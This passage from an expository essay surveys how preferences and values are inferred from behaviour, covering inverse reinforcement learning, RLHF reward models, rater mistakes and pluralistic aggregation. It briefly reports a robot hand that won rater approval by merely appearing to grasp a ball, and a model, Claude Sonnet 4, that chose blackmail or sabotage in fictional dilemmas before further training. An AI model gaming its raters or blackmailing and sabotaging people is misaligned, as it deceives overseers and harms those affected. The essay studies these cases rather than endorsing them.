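| Planner and rewards learned together, with no starting assumption | 72% | 3% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 62% | 87% |
| Exact planning algorithm | 26% | 98% |

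Prediction rates are low partly because several moves are often equally good. But the method that predicted best learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Its training didn't require high rewards to represent desirable things, so the rewards could be in any code that let the planner reproduce the moves.

### Learners, imperfect demonstrators and limited foresight

People may also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. Someone new to films might try every genre before discovering that she prefers thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's choices while she is still learning.

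Suppose first that her choices improve until, on average, she loses almost nothing by sometimes picking a genre other than her favourite. An observer who assumes each time that her last choice was her favourite will then do nearly as well as she does. But he may never learn how strong her preferences are. If she watches only thrillers, he can't tell whether she finds all the other genres just as good or dislikes them all.

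He can learn more if her choices come to follow the logit formula, because she will still watch a comedy now and then. If he knows how noisy her choices are, he can infer from how often she does so how much more she likes thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if she learns quickly enough, although their guarantee is weak for genres she hardly ever picks. The work is purely theoretical, and it assumes that experience brings her closer to choosing what she wants, which never happens with the perverse cake hater.

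Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine evidence from several people who make different mistakes. The observer states a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible, then rejects any reward function under which someone would exceed their limit.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 portals that moved travellers between places. Each simulated traveller knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards. The shortfall was 0.389 with one traveller and 0.043 with all 20. A maximum-entropy method hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the travellers' common mistakes as preferences. In another test, a small language model learned from demonstrators who could each use only one arithmetic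 tool. It ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

The method depends heavily on the stated limits on people's mistakes, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown in practice. If the observer wrongly set low limits for a group of perverse cake haters, he would conclude that they loved cake. The limits also can't exclude a reward function that values everything equally, so the method looks for rewards that separate the demonstrators' behaviour from some other behaviour that the observer assumes is much worse.

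Another source of error is limited foresight, which can change from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, use several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. A neural network decides how much weight each planner gets in each situation. They fitted this model to recordings of 52 people playing a game about crossing a road and 47 playing one about overtaking on a motorway, and tested it on episodes they had set aside:

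| Method | Actions predicted, crossing | Actions predicted, overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, with no limit on foresight | 55% | 63% |
| Foresight that varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Copying behaviour without inferring rewards | 69% | 79% |

Modeling the players' foresight more realistically, by limiting it, improved predictions of their actions. Copying the players' behavior gave the best predictions, but that method doesn't infer what they wanted. The rewards inferred with and without the limits on foresight had a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game, almost as high as the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Adding the limits therefore didn't greatly change the conclusions about what the players wanted.

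The researchers also compared the inferred foresight with people's questionnaire answers. More anxious people varied their foresight less in the crossing game (correlation −0.30), but this result was no longer statistically significant after controlling for people's scores. It is therefore weak evidence that the model measures how people plan.

### When a wrong model gives the right reward

Any model of human error will be partly wrong, so an observer needs to know which mistakes in the model are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition. Let f be the planner the observer assumes and g the one the person really uses. If her true reward function is R*, he sees the policy g(R*) and infers some R for which f(R) = g(R*). His model f tolerates the difference from g if these conditions hold:

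- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for his purposes.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce, so he never sees behaviour that is impossible under his model.
- If f were correct, all the reward functions that fitted her behaviour would be equivalent for his purposes.

Two reward functions might count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also give a version that requires the two functions to be within a set distance of each other, rather than equivalent.

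*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a version of the logit model passes the stricter test when the observer is wrong only about the amount of noise. This version values each action as if the person will choose perfectly afterwards. A wrong noise level scales every gap in value between actions by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The model fails the stricter test if the noise varies between situations. Suppose a woman chooses drinks carefully, with noise of 0.5, and chooses how to spend her evenings carelessly, with noise of 3. She prefers tea to coffee by 1 and reading to television by 3. Her log odds of choosing tea and reading are 1/0.5 = 2 and 3/3 = 1, so an observer who assumes constant noise will think that her drink matters twice as much to her as her evening, when it matters a third as much. He can still tell which drink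 and which activity she prefers. If he only needs the best policy, the logit model is adequate for any planner under which a person's most frequent actions in each state are the best ones.

Even that weaker condition excludes the soft Bellman policy used in maximum-entropy inference, because someone who follows it may often take an action that isn't the best. Confusing two standard models of noisy choice can therefore lead to inferring a reward function whose best policy is wrong.

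If an observer assumes that people choose perfectly, almost any error they make will lead to a wrong conclusion about their values. A perfect chooser who sometimes tidies and sometimes relaxes in the same situation must find the two equally good. So if a woman prefers tidying but does it on only 73% of days, and relaxes on the rest because of lapses, the observer will wrongly conclude that she is indifferent.

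*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification of the model can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. Rare actions illustrate how this could happen. If a driver takes a wrong turn once in 1,000 trips, the logit model with noise of 1 implies that the wrong turn is worth 6.9 less to her than the right one. But if almost all these wrong turns were lapses of attention, and she would otherwise take the turn once in 100,000 trips, the gap should be 11.5.

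These results show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, tested many biases in simulation. Wrong models of the person's biases led to large errors in the inferred values, but more accurate models reduced them. A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. In one example, a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes is larger, so her behavior doesn't show which prize she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which reveals her preference.

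Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses how to learn the relative weight a person gives to the two possible mistakes in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Clear cases reveal little, because almost any weighting leads to the same decision. The paper proves that less certain cases make the weighting easier to identify, in some circumstances even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

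### How people read one another's values

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. No friend of the woman who eats cake every night would seriously suspect that she hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, about which rewards are likely and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue them. They call these *normative assumptions*. The cake example needs several:

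| Assumption | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|
| People usually act in ways that serve their aims | She hates cake and does the opposite of what she wants |
| People have familiar likes and dislikes | She has no preferences about anything |
| A person plans in the same way in similar situations | She is rational about breakfast and perverse about dessert |
| Plans made away from temptation count for more than choices made in front of it | She cares more about cake than about the diet she keeps planning |

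An evolutionary argument for the first assumption, that creatures that always defeated their own aims would have died out, works only if those aims included survival. Armstrong and Mindermann note that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

I think the reply succeeds against the perverse cake hater. An observer couldn't attribute aims to anyone without assuming that people roughly pursue them, and he loses little by assuming it. The last row of the table is more contentious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite the disagreement that Slovic and Tversky found over Allais's problem. An observer can therefore rely on common sense to reject absurd explanations, but it helps him less in deciding whether a particular choice was a mistake.

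Evidence about how a person makes decisions could supply some of the information about her values that her behaviour does not. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob is betting confidently, and she calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above or below 0.5. But the observer would need to know which variable represented that chance, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain.

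## Learning from comparisons when people hold mistaken beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from what she does. Developers of AI systems more often show her two of a system's outputs and ask which is better. She only has to recognise a good result, not achieve it herself. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so developers have to assume that people tend to pick what they prefer. Developers also have to consider what she thinks she is choosing. If she prefers one half-finished plan to another, she may value what it has already achieved, or she may expect it to end well, and she could be wrong about that.

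### Training a reward model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use the answers to train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each response a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit formula with the noise set at 1, connects the scores with the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

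Training searches for the scores that make the raters' choices most likely. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

Suppose A has a score of 0.2, B has a score of 0.5, and the rater picks A. The model gave this choice a probability of only 43%, so the loss is 0.85. To reduce the loss, the update raises A's score and lowers B's, each by the step size, say 0.5, times 0.57, the probability the model gave to B. A's score rises to 0.49 and B's falls to 0.21. The model now gives her choice a probability of 57%, and the loss is 0.57. If the model had already given her choice a probability of 99%, each score would have moved by only 0.005.

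Only differences between scores affect the loss, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a reward model's scores have no absolute meaning. In practice, each update changes the network's parameters, which also changes the scores of other responses. This lets the model score responses that nobody has compared, but it can also cause errors. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a model which scores responses by a limited set of features may rank B above A even if every rater prefers A. This can happen when other comparisons change the shared parameters in a way that raises B's score relative to A's.

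The formula also assumes that raters take equal care over every pair. Suppose the log odds of choosing A over B and of choosing B over C are both 1. The formula then implies log odds of 2 for A over C. If raters give that pair half as much attention, the log odds may be only 1, and no set of scores fits all three comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the scores in such cases depend on which pairs the developer asks about.

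Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Ideally, this multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two responses were originally equally likely and their scores differ by 0.5, the model will produce the higher-scoring one 62% of the time when β is 1, and 99% of the time when β is 10. A small error in the scores can therefore have a large effect on behaviour.

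### Where developers still use comparisons

In 2026, developers often reward a system directly for correct answers when a program can check them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team chose this method over RLHF because every training task could be checked this way, and a reward model would have added noise. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning when training systems for reasoning and agent work.

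But RLHF remains common elsewhere. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers of reasoning models still use it heavily. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing reward model instead of new human labels in its RLHF stage. It warns that a higher score doesn't always mean a better response. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula without training a separate reward model.

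Comparisons are now most useful for qualities that no program can check, so raters' mistakes are also harder to catch. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people to train a system to write explanations that people prefer. The explanations often pointed to signs of a human author even when an AI had written the text in question.

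### Three ways to judge a half-finished plan

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study how raters compare short clips of behaviour. A version of their main example takes place in a corridor of six squares, with treasure on square 6 and a robot on square 2. Each step costs 1, and reaching the treasure earns 10 and ends the task. In clip A, the robot takes one step left to square 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right to square 4. A rater might score the clips in any of these ways:

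- *Partial return* is the total reward within the clip. A gets −1 and B gets −2, so she prefers A, whatever she thinks will happen next.
- *Cumulative advantage* measures how much worse each move is than the best available one, and adds up the results. The step left puts the robot two steps further behind than a step right would, so A gets −2. B gets 0, because both its moves are the best available.
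- *Bootstrapped return* is the reward within the clip plus V, the value she places on where the clip ends. From square 4 the robot needs two more steps, so V is 8 and B gets −2 + 8 = 6. From square 1 it needs five, so V is 5 and A gets 4.

Now suppose she wrongly believes that a robot moving left from square 1 ends up on square 6. She would then think clip A leaves the robot one step from the treasure.

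| Model of her choice | A, true belief | B, true belief | A, false belief | B, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return both predict that she will choose B 88% of the time if she knows the corridor, and A 88% of the time if she believes in the shortcut. The predictions match because both clips start on the same square. They would differ if she compared clip B with one in which the robot steps from square 5 onto the treasure. Every move in both of those clips is the best available, so a rater who uses cumulative advantage would be indifferent, but one who uses bootstrapped return would have a preference because the returns are 6 and 9.

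### What the developer infers

Suppose the rater believes in the shortcut and uses bootstrapped return. If the developer makes the usual assumption that she uses partial return, he will attribute her choice of A to a high reward for reaching square 1. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that when raters compare single steps from the same starting point, the rewards he infers equal her values V up to a constant.

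This mistake can be disastrous even if her beliefs are true. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states, which could describe a student whose exams come up about every 100 days. A day of revision has a reward of −1 and lets her pass an exam the next day, which has a reward of 100. Other days have a reward of 0, so she averages (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 a day. Because revision leads to passing, the developer might infer that revision has a reward of 5. An assistant that maximised the inferred rewards would then have her revise for ever, since they average 5 a day for constant revision and about 1 a day for taking the exams. Her actual reward would be −1 every day, the worst possible result.

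A developer who assumes cumulative advantage makes a different mistake in the corridor. He knows there is no shortcut and thinks she knows it too, so he concludes that moving left must be rewarding in itself and trains a robot that will push against the wall.

If he assumes bootstrapped return, he can attribute her choice to a high V on square 1. He can check this by comparing clips that end in the same place, because V then cancels out. For example, two steps from square 2 to square 4 earn 1 less reward than one step from square 3 to square 4, whatever she believes about shortcuts. He learns the rewards from comparisons like this and V from her other choices.

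### When the theorem separates goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy support this method with a representation theorem. It concerns a rater's ranking of clips and her ranking of lotteries over endless futures, and has two axioms:

- Reward representation: there is a reward function r such that she ranks one lottery over futures at least as high as another exactly when its expected total reward is at least as high. (The totals use a discount factor that approaches 1.)
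- Alignment: she has some picture of how the robot will go on to act and how the world will respond. She ranks clips exactly as she would rank the lotteries over futures that begin with each clip and continue according to this picture. In the picture, where the robot starts must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

If both axioms hold, the bootstrapped return for some pair of functions r and V represents her ranking of clips. In every such pair, r also represents her ranking of futures.

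Her beliefs about the future may be entirely false. V measures how much better or worse than average she expects things to go after the clip. Different beliefs would change V and the average, but subtracting the same average from the reward at every step doesn't affect how she ranks futures. The condition on starting points is necessary because if she thought the robot could get stuck forever in a good place or a bad one, there would be no single average to subtract.

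Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed lotteries to measure distances between utilities. Here, long clips can serve the same purpose, because a clip in which the robot spends 30% of its time in one state and the rest in another resembles a lottery with those probabilities.

The theorem assumes the developer knows how she ranks every pair of clips, including pairs with different starting points. If both clips in each pair started on the same square of the corridor, he could add a shaping term to the rewards and subtract it from V without changing any predicted choice. She may sometimes choose the wrong clip, as long as she picks the one she prefers more than half the time.

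Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One rater wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. After about 15,000 comparisons of short clips, the method recovered the same rewards from both raters, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when V had more influence on their choices, and faster when both clips ended in the same state.

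These raters followed the bootstrapped model exactly. The method also works for raters who use partial return, since that is the same as setting V to 0 everywhere. But if a rater uses cumulative advantage and has false beliefs, none of the three models recovers her goals, because her mistake affects how she judges each move and not just where the clip ends. The method requires the clips to show everything she cares about and her beliefs to stay the same as she watches. The second condition would fail if, for instance, she saw the robot hit the wall in one clip and stopped believing in the shortcut.

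### When the rater misunderstands what she sees

Raters can also be wrong about what has already happened. In one early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of it. A developer who knew the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball could reward grasping instead of what the hand actually did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) turns this idea into a general theory.

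In this model, a person cares about certain features of an AI system's outputs and gives each feature a weight. The true value of an output is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by its weight. For simplicity, the model uses numerical ratings instead of comparisons. The person rates each output using the same weights, but with the strengths she believes the features have. The developer knows her ratings, the true strengths and her beliefs about them, and wants to find the weights.

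One of their examples concerns computer code. In this simplified version, the rater examines three programs:

| Program | Vulnerability she believes it has | Simplicity | Validity | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Program 2 also has a vulnerability, which she has missed. The developer can infer from her ratings of programs 1 and 2 alone that validity has a weight of 3 and simplicity a weight of 2, but any weight for vulnerabilities fits those ratings. If he assumed that she had noticed the one in program 2, he might even conclude that she likes them. Her rating of program 3, whose vulnerability she does notice, shows that vulnerabilities have a weight of −5. Program 2 is therefore worth −5 + 2 + 3 = 0 to her, although she rated it 5.

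Lang and Forré define the *ambiguity* as all the differences in the outputs' true values that could result from changing the weights without changing any of her ratings. They call a belief model *complete* if there are no such differences. A model is complete if the developer can get the true features of every possible output by adding and subtracting multiples of the features she believed she saw. For example, the true features of program 2 are (1, 1, 1), which equals (1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 1), the features she believed she saw in program 3 plus those in program 2 minus those in program 1. Combining her ratings in the same way gives −2 + 5 − 3 = 0, the true value of program 2. If he already knows something about the weights, such as that two of them are always opposite, he may need fewer ratings.

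In the corridor example, the developer could estimate the rater's false expectations from her choices, but here he has to know what she believes before he can interpret her ratings. If he knows that she missed a vulnerability, he could often tell her about it, so the theory is most useful when she couldn't understand the problem or has too many outputs to recheck.

He may not even know which features she thinks in terms of. Lang and Forré show that he can use a richer model instead, as long as it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that her real model allows. If the richer model is complete, it gives the right values, but its extra flexibility can leave more ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but this still needs to be tested in experiments.

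### Pooling people with different aims

So far, all the comparisons have come from one person, but reward models usually combine the answers of many. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who they are or which instructions they followed.

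Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose this information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the rest, who find it distracting. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so mentioning the grant does more good than harm. But 80% of users prefer responses without it, so the reward model scores those responses 1.39 higher, and training discourages the chatbot from mentioning it.

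More data of this kind would not help. If the information were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average value would be −0.4, but everyone would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. The reward model gets the order right if hidden context affects every option in the same random way, but here the hidden context affects low-income students' view of one kind of response.

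With more than two options, the reward model ranks responses by their average share of wins if raters compare every pair equally often. This voting rule, known as the *Borda count*, doesn't simply follow the majority either. The model ranks responses this way because training settles when the updates cancel out, and each response's predicted share of wins then equals its actual share.

Suppose 70% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 30% rank them B, C, A. The developer then adds a near-copy of C:

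| Response | Average share of wins | Share after adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
| B | 65% | 77% |
| C | 15% | 27% |

B overtakes A because the copy gives it another easy win, although nobody's preferences have changed. The 70% could put A back on top by pretending to like B least, so the rule also rewards dishonest answers. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but the developer still has to decide how to measure resemblance.

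### What later methods can and can't fix

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to give each response a range of scores instead of one. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that raters may be judging by different standards. In their tests on data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, the method detected the mixture without labels showing which ratings were which kind.

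*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids scores. It looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy. In the example above, it chooses A with or without the copy. If three equal groups of raters rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB from best to worst, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nash learning then produces each response a third of the time.

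Halpern and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that raters choose by the logit formula with a small amount of noise, σ. They report that, in the worst case, the best policy gives people about 1/(2σ) times as much average reward as Nash learning does, and that no other method using one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a smaller loss. For a standard reward model, the worst-case ratio is at least about 1/σ. But Nash learning would still leave out the Pell Grant, because 80% of users prefer an answer without it.

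Developers can learn more by keeping track of who gave each answer. If half of all raters choose A over B, the raters may all be indifferent, or they may be evenly split between strong opposing views. Asking each person twice would help, because indifferent people would often change their answers and the others rarely would. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of people under fairly mild conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related result, in which developers need rankings of at least three responses.

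Others fit more than one reward function. *MiCRo* (2025) uses a mixture of Bradley–Terry models for different groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each rater her own weights on shared reward components, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies how to infer a new person's rewards from a few of her comparisons. A chatbot with such a model could mention the grant to students who want to hear about it, without weighing their interests against anyone else's. But a low-income student who wrongly thinks she isn't eligible would also reject the information, and a reward model fitted to her choices alone would learn not to offer it to her.

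## Whether preferences are an adequate stand-in for values

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an observer who knows a woman's preferences exactly may still not know what she values, because her preferences are only the end result of her values and reasons. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% never said what values are, and 82% used preferences in their place. These figures probably overstate how common this is, since they drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on learning from human feedback.

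Critics of preferences make several different objections, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another:

| What the objection concerns | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms | She can't rank two careers, so no utility function fits her exactly | Models that leave some options unranked |
| Choice as evidence | She works late because of social pressure, but the observer infers ambition | More varied choices, or other evidence such as her reasons |
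| Preference as the target | An app has taught her to want what it supplies | A separate standard for how a helper should treat her |

### What a ranking leaves out

Philosophers call an evaluative concept *thin* if it expresses only approval or disapproval, as "better" does, and *thick* if it also describes something, as "honest" and "funny" do. Preference is a thin concept. Suppose a novelist's plot doesn't work, and two people prefer a chatbot that gently tells her so to one that flatters her. One cares about honesty and the other about the gentle tone. They would disagree about a blunt reply, but we can't tell that from the preference they share.

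A utility function over every possible reply would include this disagreement. An observer never has that much data, though, so he has to generalize from a few choices to new cases, which requires knowing why people made them. The form of the function can add to the problem, because a reward function that depends only on the current state can't express a wish to keep a promise unless the state includes a record of the promise.

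One solution is to score each reply for honesty and kindness, and make utility a weighted sum of the scores. Tan and colleagues think this is too simple. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, a person has to work out someone else's goal and whether the action advances it. This seems to be an objection to crude scores more than to utility functions, since a program could calculate a score in as many steps as it needs. Their stronger objection is that a weighted sum assumes a person always has some rate at which she would trade honesty for kindness, when sometimes she may have none.

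Tan and colleagues propose a three-stage model. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, tries to weigh the results against one another, and then decides, even if some options remain unranked. They suggest learning the values from text as well as from decisions, because language models seem to have learned roughly what many evaluative words mean. They offer the model as a research proposal and don't fit it to data.

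An experiment on AI training gives some support to the idea that reasons matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model that sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of such choices only from 22% to 15%. With examples in which the assistant also tended to explain its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The behaviour was good in both sets, so the model seems to have learned something from the explanations that it didn't learn from the choices alone. The experiment didn't test whether the same is true of an observer learning about a person.

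### Options that a person can't rank

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, defines incommensurable things as ones that "lack a common measure" and notes that philosophers have used the word for many loosely related ideas. The one that is a problem for utility functions is incomparability, where neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better to her. If both had equal utility for her, she would have to prefer law once it offered a slightly higher salary. But she may find the choice as hard as before. In that case, she neither preferred one of the original careers nor ranked them equally, which violates completeness.

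*The small improvement argument* (2008) replies that such cases don't establish strict incomparability, because "better than" may simply be vague. A few philosophers think that one career is better and she doesn't know which. If they are right, a helper could try to find out, but if there is nothing to know, a helper who chooses for her settles a question she has left open.

Most methods for collecting preferences hide the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare AI outputs generally have to pick one and can't say that the two are incomparable. This can make a reasonable person look irrational. If the woman has to choose, she might pick music over the better-paid legal job on Monday and the ordinary legal job over music on Tuesday. She also prefers the better-paid legal job to the ordinary one,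 so her preferences appear cyclic.

An observer could avoid this by allowing "neither" as an answer and describing her with several utility functions instead of one. Suppose law scores 8 for security and 4 for fulfilment, while music scores 3 and 9. She thinks security deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, but can't be more precise. She prefers an option only if it wins at every weight in that range:

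| Option | Value if security has 40% of the weight | Value if security has 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Law | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Law with a small rise (security 8.5) | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Law with a large rise (security 12) | 7.2 | 8.8 |

Only the large rise makes law better than music. The observer could estimate the range of weights by asking at what salary she would definitely take the legal job and at what salary she would definitely refuse it. Tan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 which found that people have incomplete preferences.

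A simpler method ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that this leaves far too many pairs of options unranked, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The method also can't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Limiting how much weight each respect can be given solves the first problem, and checking whether a small improvement to one option makes it better than the other can solve the second.

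Some decision theorists argue that gaps in a ranking are irrational because they expose a person to losses. The woman might swap the better-paid legal job for music, since she prefers neither, and then swap music for the ordinary legal job, which is worse than the job she started with. Tan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work by Thornley and Petersen. If she never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down, she refuses the second swap and loses nothing.

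Preferences can be complete even when values conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "trumping", where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. Someone who puts any gain in liberty above any sum of money can still rank every option. But her preferences violate continuity, because she prefers even a tiny chance of more liberty to any sum of money. An observer should model her as comparing liberty first and using money only to break ties.

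### Reading motives from choices

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that choices reflect addiction, passing fads and social pressure as well as values. When someone puts her career before her relationships, for example, an observer can't tell from her choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations.

A defender of inference from behaviour can reply that a better set of choices would separate some of these motives. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied people who chose between two ways of paying themselves and another player. Suppose someone prefers 3 each to 4 for herself and 2 for the other player. She may want the other player to have more, or she may dislike inequality. As long as the total is fixed and she is ahead, any gift to the other player also narrows the gap. We could separate the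 two motives by offering her either 3 each, or 3 for herself and 5 for the other player. She would take the second option if she wants the other player to have more, and the first if she dislikes inequality.

Stanley and colleagues varied the payoffs at random to separate such motives. Most people gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own. Participants also predicted the choices of other players and of programmed agents. A model that used Bayes's rule to update estimates of each motive's strength on a continuous scale matched these predictions more closely than over 15,000 models that sorted players into types.

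This is good evidence that choices can reveal more than a bare ranking, but getting it required a tightly controlled game. Stanley and colleagues designed the game to exclude motives such as reputation and reciprocity, which would be hard to exclude from a decision about a career. They also acknowledge that the results depend on the formula for utility. If the formula has no term for altruism, concern for others will look like a dislike of inequality. They chose their formula from 526 candidates, which reduces this risk but can't reveal a motive that none of the candidates included.

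Asking people for their reasons has limits too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines values as "systematic preferences" and argues that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on. If so, an observer who only asked questions would miss values he could have found by watching how people behave.

### Values as means and ends

Nobody could observe a person's attitude to everything she might care about. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that an observer doesn't need to, because people value many things as means to a smaller number of ends. For example, most of us are confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, without having seen them near one. We assume that the stranger cares about staying healthy and infer the dislike of scorpions from that.

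In de Font-Reaulx's proposal, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact is the difference she expects o to make to the probability of another outcome x, multiplied by how much x matters to her. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −100 and avoiding it a value of 0. She thinks a vaccination would reduce her risk from 30% to 10%, so its impact is −10 − (−30) = 20. If she gives the injection itself a value of −5 because she dislikes needles, being vaccinated is worth 20 − 5 = 15 to her.

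Now a nasal spray comes out, which she thinks would reduce the risk to 12%. Since it needs no needle, it is worth −12 − (−30) = 18 to her, so the observer can predict that she will prefer it. He couldn't have predicted this from a utility function that contained only the value of vaccination, 15.

De Font-Reaulx says that inverse reinforcement learning would wrongly infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. But the method can attribute her choice to her dislike of flu if the observer includes flu in the model and knows what she believes about it.

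Beliefs and utilities are just as hard to separate in the hierarchy. The vaccination would also have an impact of 20 if Miriam disliked flu by only 50 but thought the vaccine reduced her risk from 50% to 10%. Or she may not care about flu and need the vaccination for her job. A Bayesian model relies on its prior to choose between such explanations. This works well in the scorpion example, where nearly everyone shares the relevant end, but less well when people differ in what they ultimately care about.

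The proposal also doesn't avoid the objection from incomparability. It gives every outcome a single number, on the grounds that the brain seems to calculate with a common currency of subjective value. If the brain does this even for careers, Raz's example needs another explanation, such as uncertainty about one's own values. If it doesn't, the observer could replace each number with a range, but he could then make fewer predictions.

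The hierarchy does add an account of why a person values something, which is part of what Tan and colleagues found missing. An observer could test this account by measuring people's ends and beliefs, predicting their attitudes to things they have never encountered, and asking them about those things. De Font-Reaulx reports no such test. The paper also leaves open what a helper should do when a value depends on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke because he thinks it is harmless.

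### Thick models of value

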